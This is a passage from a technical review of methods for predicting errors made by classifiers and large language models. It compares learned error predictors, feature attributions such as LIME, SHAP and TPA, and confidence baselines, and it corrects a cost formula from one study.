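| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |

On texts, the error predictor outperforms the single measures for all seven models, by 3.7 points on average, though the lead is under one point for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. On videos, it outperforms them for only three models and ties with them for two more. Each video test contains just 45 errors, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The training sets also differ in size, with about 3,500 examples for texts and 800 for videos.

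In the ablations, the answer probabilities usually mattered most. Leaving out the reported confidence raised costs by about 5 to 15%. The flags helped noticeably with two of the Gemini models, although inconclusive answers made up less than 5% of the data. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more confident without improving calibration, so Bachar and colleagues left those features out.

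The savings they report need more caution than the AUROC values. They put the cost of a human review, $c_{\text{rev}}$, at 0.64 times the cost of a missed error, $c_{\text{mis}}$. With $M$ missed errors, $K$ caught errors and $U$ unnecessary reviews, their total is

$$C = c_{\text{mis}}M + (c_{\text{rev}} - c_{\text{mis}})K + c_{\text{rev}}U .$$

A caught error should cost one review, but the formula also subtracts $c_{\text{mis}}$. This counts the benefit twice, because the error has already dropped out of $M$. For GPT-4o-mini on texts, the published cost is \$38, compared with \$127 for trusting every answer. Judging by the F1 scores, reviewers saw about 100 of the 135 errors among 148 escalated posts. At \$0.94 per missed error and \$0.60 per review, the corrected cost is about \$122. That is still much cheaper than the best confidence baseline, which costs about \$220 by the same count,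 but it saves little compared with having no reviewers. For the other six models, the corrected cost is at least as high as that of trusting every answer. At these prices, sending a post to a person saves money only if the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong, and few verdicts are that doubtful. The predictor would be more useful if reviews were cheaper or mistakes costlier.

None of these three studies tests attributions. Their tasks, base models and measures also differ from one another and from Ye and Durrett's, so comparing their figures cannot show whether LIME or SHAP would have predicted errors better or worse than the features used, or would have improved the predictions if added to them.

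### Attributions when the classifier is a large language model

LIME and SHAP are harder to use with large language models, partly because they require many queries. Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, estimated Shapley values for 100 adjectives placed in the instructions of exam questions. This took 57,000 calls per model, with 200 combinations of adjectives for each of 285 questions.

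Malmqvist needed no probabilities, because each call was scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An error predictor can't use that score without knowing the right answer. It could instead record whether the model repeats the answer it gave to the full text, but a yes or no carries less information than a probability, so a stable estimate would take more calls. Also, as *llmSHAP* (2025) points out, Shapley values assume that the same input always produces the same output. Language models are usually set to sample their answers at random, so the properties that make Shapley values attractive are no longer guaranteed.

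Confidence is also a weaker baseline when a model's probabilities are missing or unreliable. *MADE* (2026), which tested models on reports of harm from medical devices, found that self-reported confidence was a poor guide to errors and that models which reason before answering did not give meaningful uncertainty estimates. Fine-tuned classifiers were the most reliable at abstaining when they should. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found that entropy alone led to unreliable decisions about when to abstain. Adding a probe trained to recognise correct answers generally helped across three question-answering benchmarks and four families of models. Signals beyond confidence can therefore improve error prediction, but a trained probe already provides some of that improvement.

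Long inputs are probably the most serious obstacle. Tasks for AI agents can easily run to 12,000 tokens. Ye and Durrett used 2,048 masked versions of each input. With that many, the model would have to read about 25 million tokens for one 12,000-token input, and LIME would still have to estimate 12,000 coefficients from 2,048 observations. In practice, one would have to mask whole sentences or paragraphs, so the proper noun that revealed the misleading sentences in question answering would no longer have its own score.

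### A test against rivals on the same data

Methods that read attributions from inside the model avoid the repeated queries. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, come closest to directly testing attributions against other error signals in language models. They detect answers that contradict or go beyond the documents the model was given, rather than wrong labels.

TPA splits the probability of each generated word into contributions from seven sources, including the question, the documents, the words written so far and the layers thought to store the model's own knowledge. It then averages each source's contributions by part of speech, much as Ye and Durrett summed LIME scores, and passes the 126 resulting features to a set of decision trees. The table below gives AUROC values on the RAGTruth dataset. The strongest competing method in every row is Novo, which uses the activity of selected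 attention heads.

| Base model | TPA | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.787 | 0.761 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.910 | 0.842 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.824 | 0.792 |

Grouping by part of speech raised F1 on this dataset by 1.8 to 4.6 points over averaging each source across all words. The trees also learned different rules for different models. A large contribution from the final normalisation layer to numbers indicated a made-up answer in Llama2-7B but a sound one in Llama2-13B, so a predictor trained for one model may mislead on another.

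This is good evidence that some form of attribution can compete with modern alternatives, but it doesn't show how much the attributions add beyond the model's confidence. The seven contributions sum to the probability of the word, so TPA's features include the model's average confidence in its nouns, numbers and so on, and Lu and colleagues did not train the trees on those averages alone. TPA also requires access to the model's internals, which rules it out for closed services, and it took about 20 seconds per answer.

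### Explaining failures that are already known

Attributions might still be useful after a failure has come to light. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, find the point where a model's answer first goes wrong and ask why it chose the wrong token over a better one. The quantity they explain is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two,

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{wrong token}) - \ell(\text{better token}),$$

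which they trace back to the words of the prompt by layer-wise relevance propagation. In one example, a user forbids commas and Qwen3-0.6B writes one anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted strongly against the comma, but had little effect. In the larger Qwen3-4B it clearly did count against it.

The method applied to only 17% to 41% of the failures in each of four benchmarks, mostly because the others had no single replacement token that corrected the answer. In the cases where it did apply, the attributions usually offered a visible explanation for failures in following instructions, writing code and acting as an agent. Many errors in mathematics remained unexplained, even after the researchers traced the influences layer by layer. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word. These judgements were partly subjective. The two annotators agreed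 on the pattern in only 39% to 58% of cases before they discussed their definitions.

None of this predicts errors, since the analysis starts from a known mistake and a known correction. Tan and colleagues also examined only failures. In a sample of 60, masking an average of 1.7 highly ranked words changed the wrong token every time. They present this as evidence that the attributions are faithful, but masking might change a correct token just as easily, as with short reviews that depend on one word. One could adapt the method to predict errors by comparing the model's chosen token with its second choice, which doesn't require knowing the right answer, and checking whether neglected instructions are more common before wrong tokens than before right ones.
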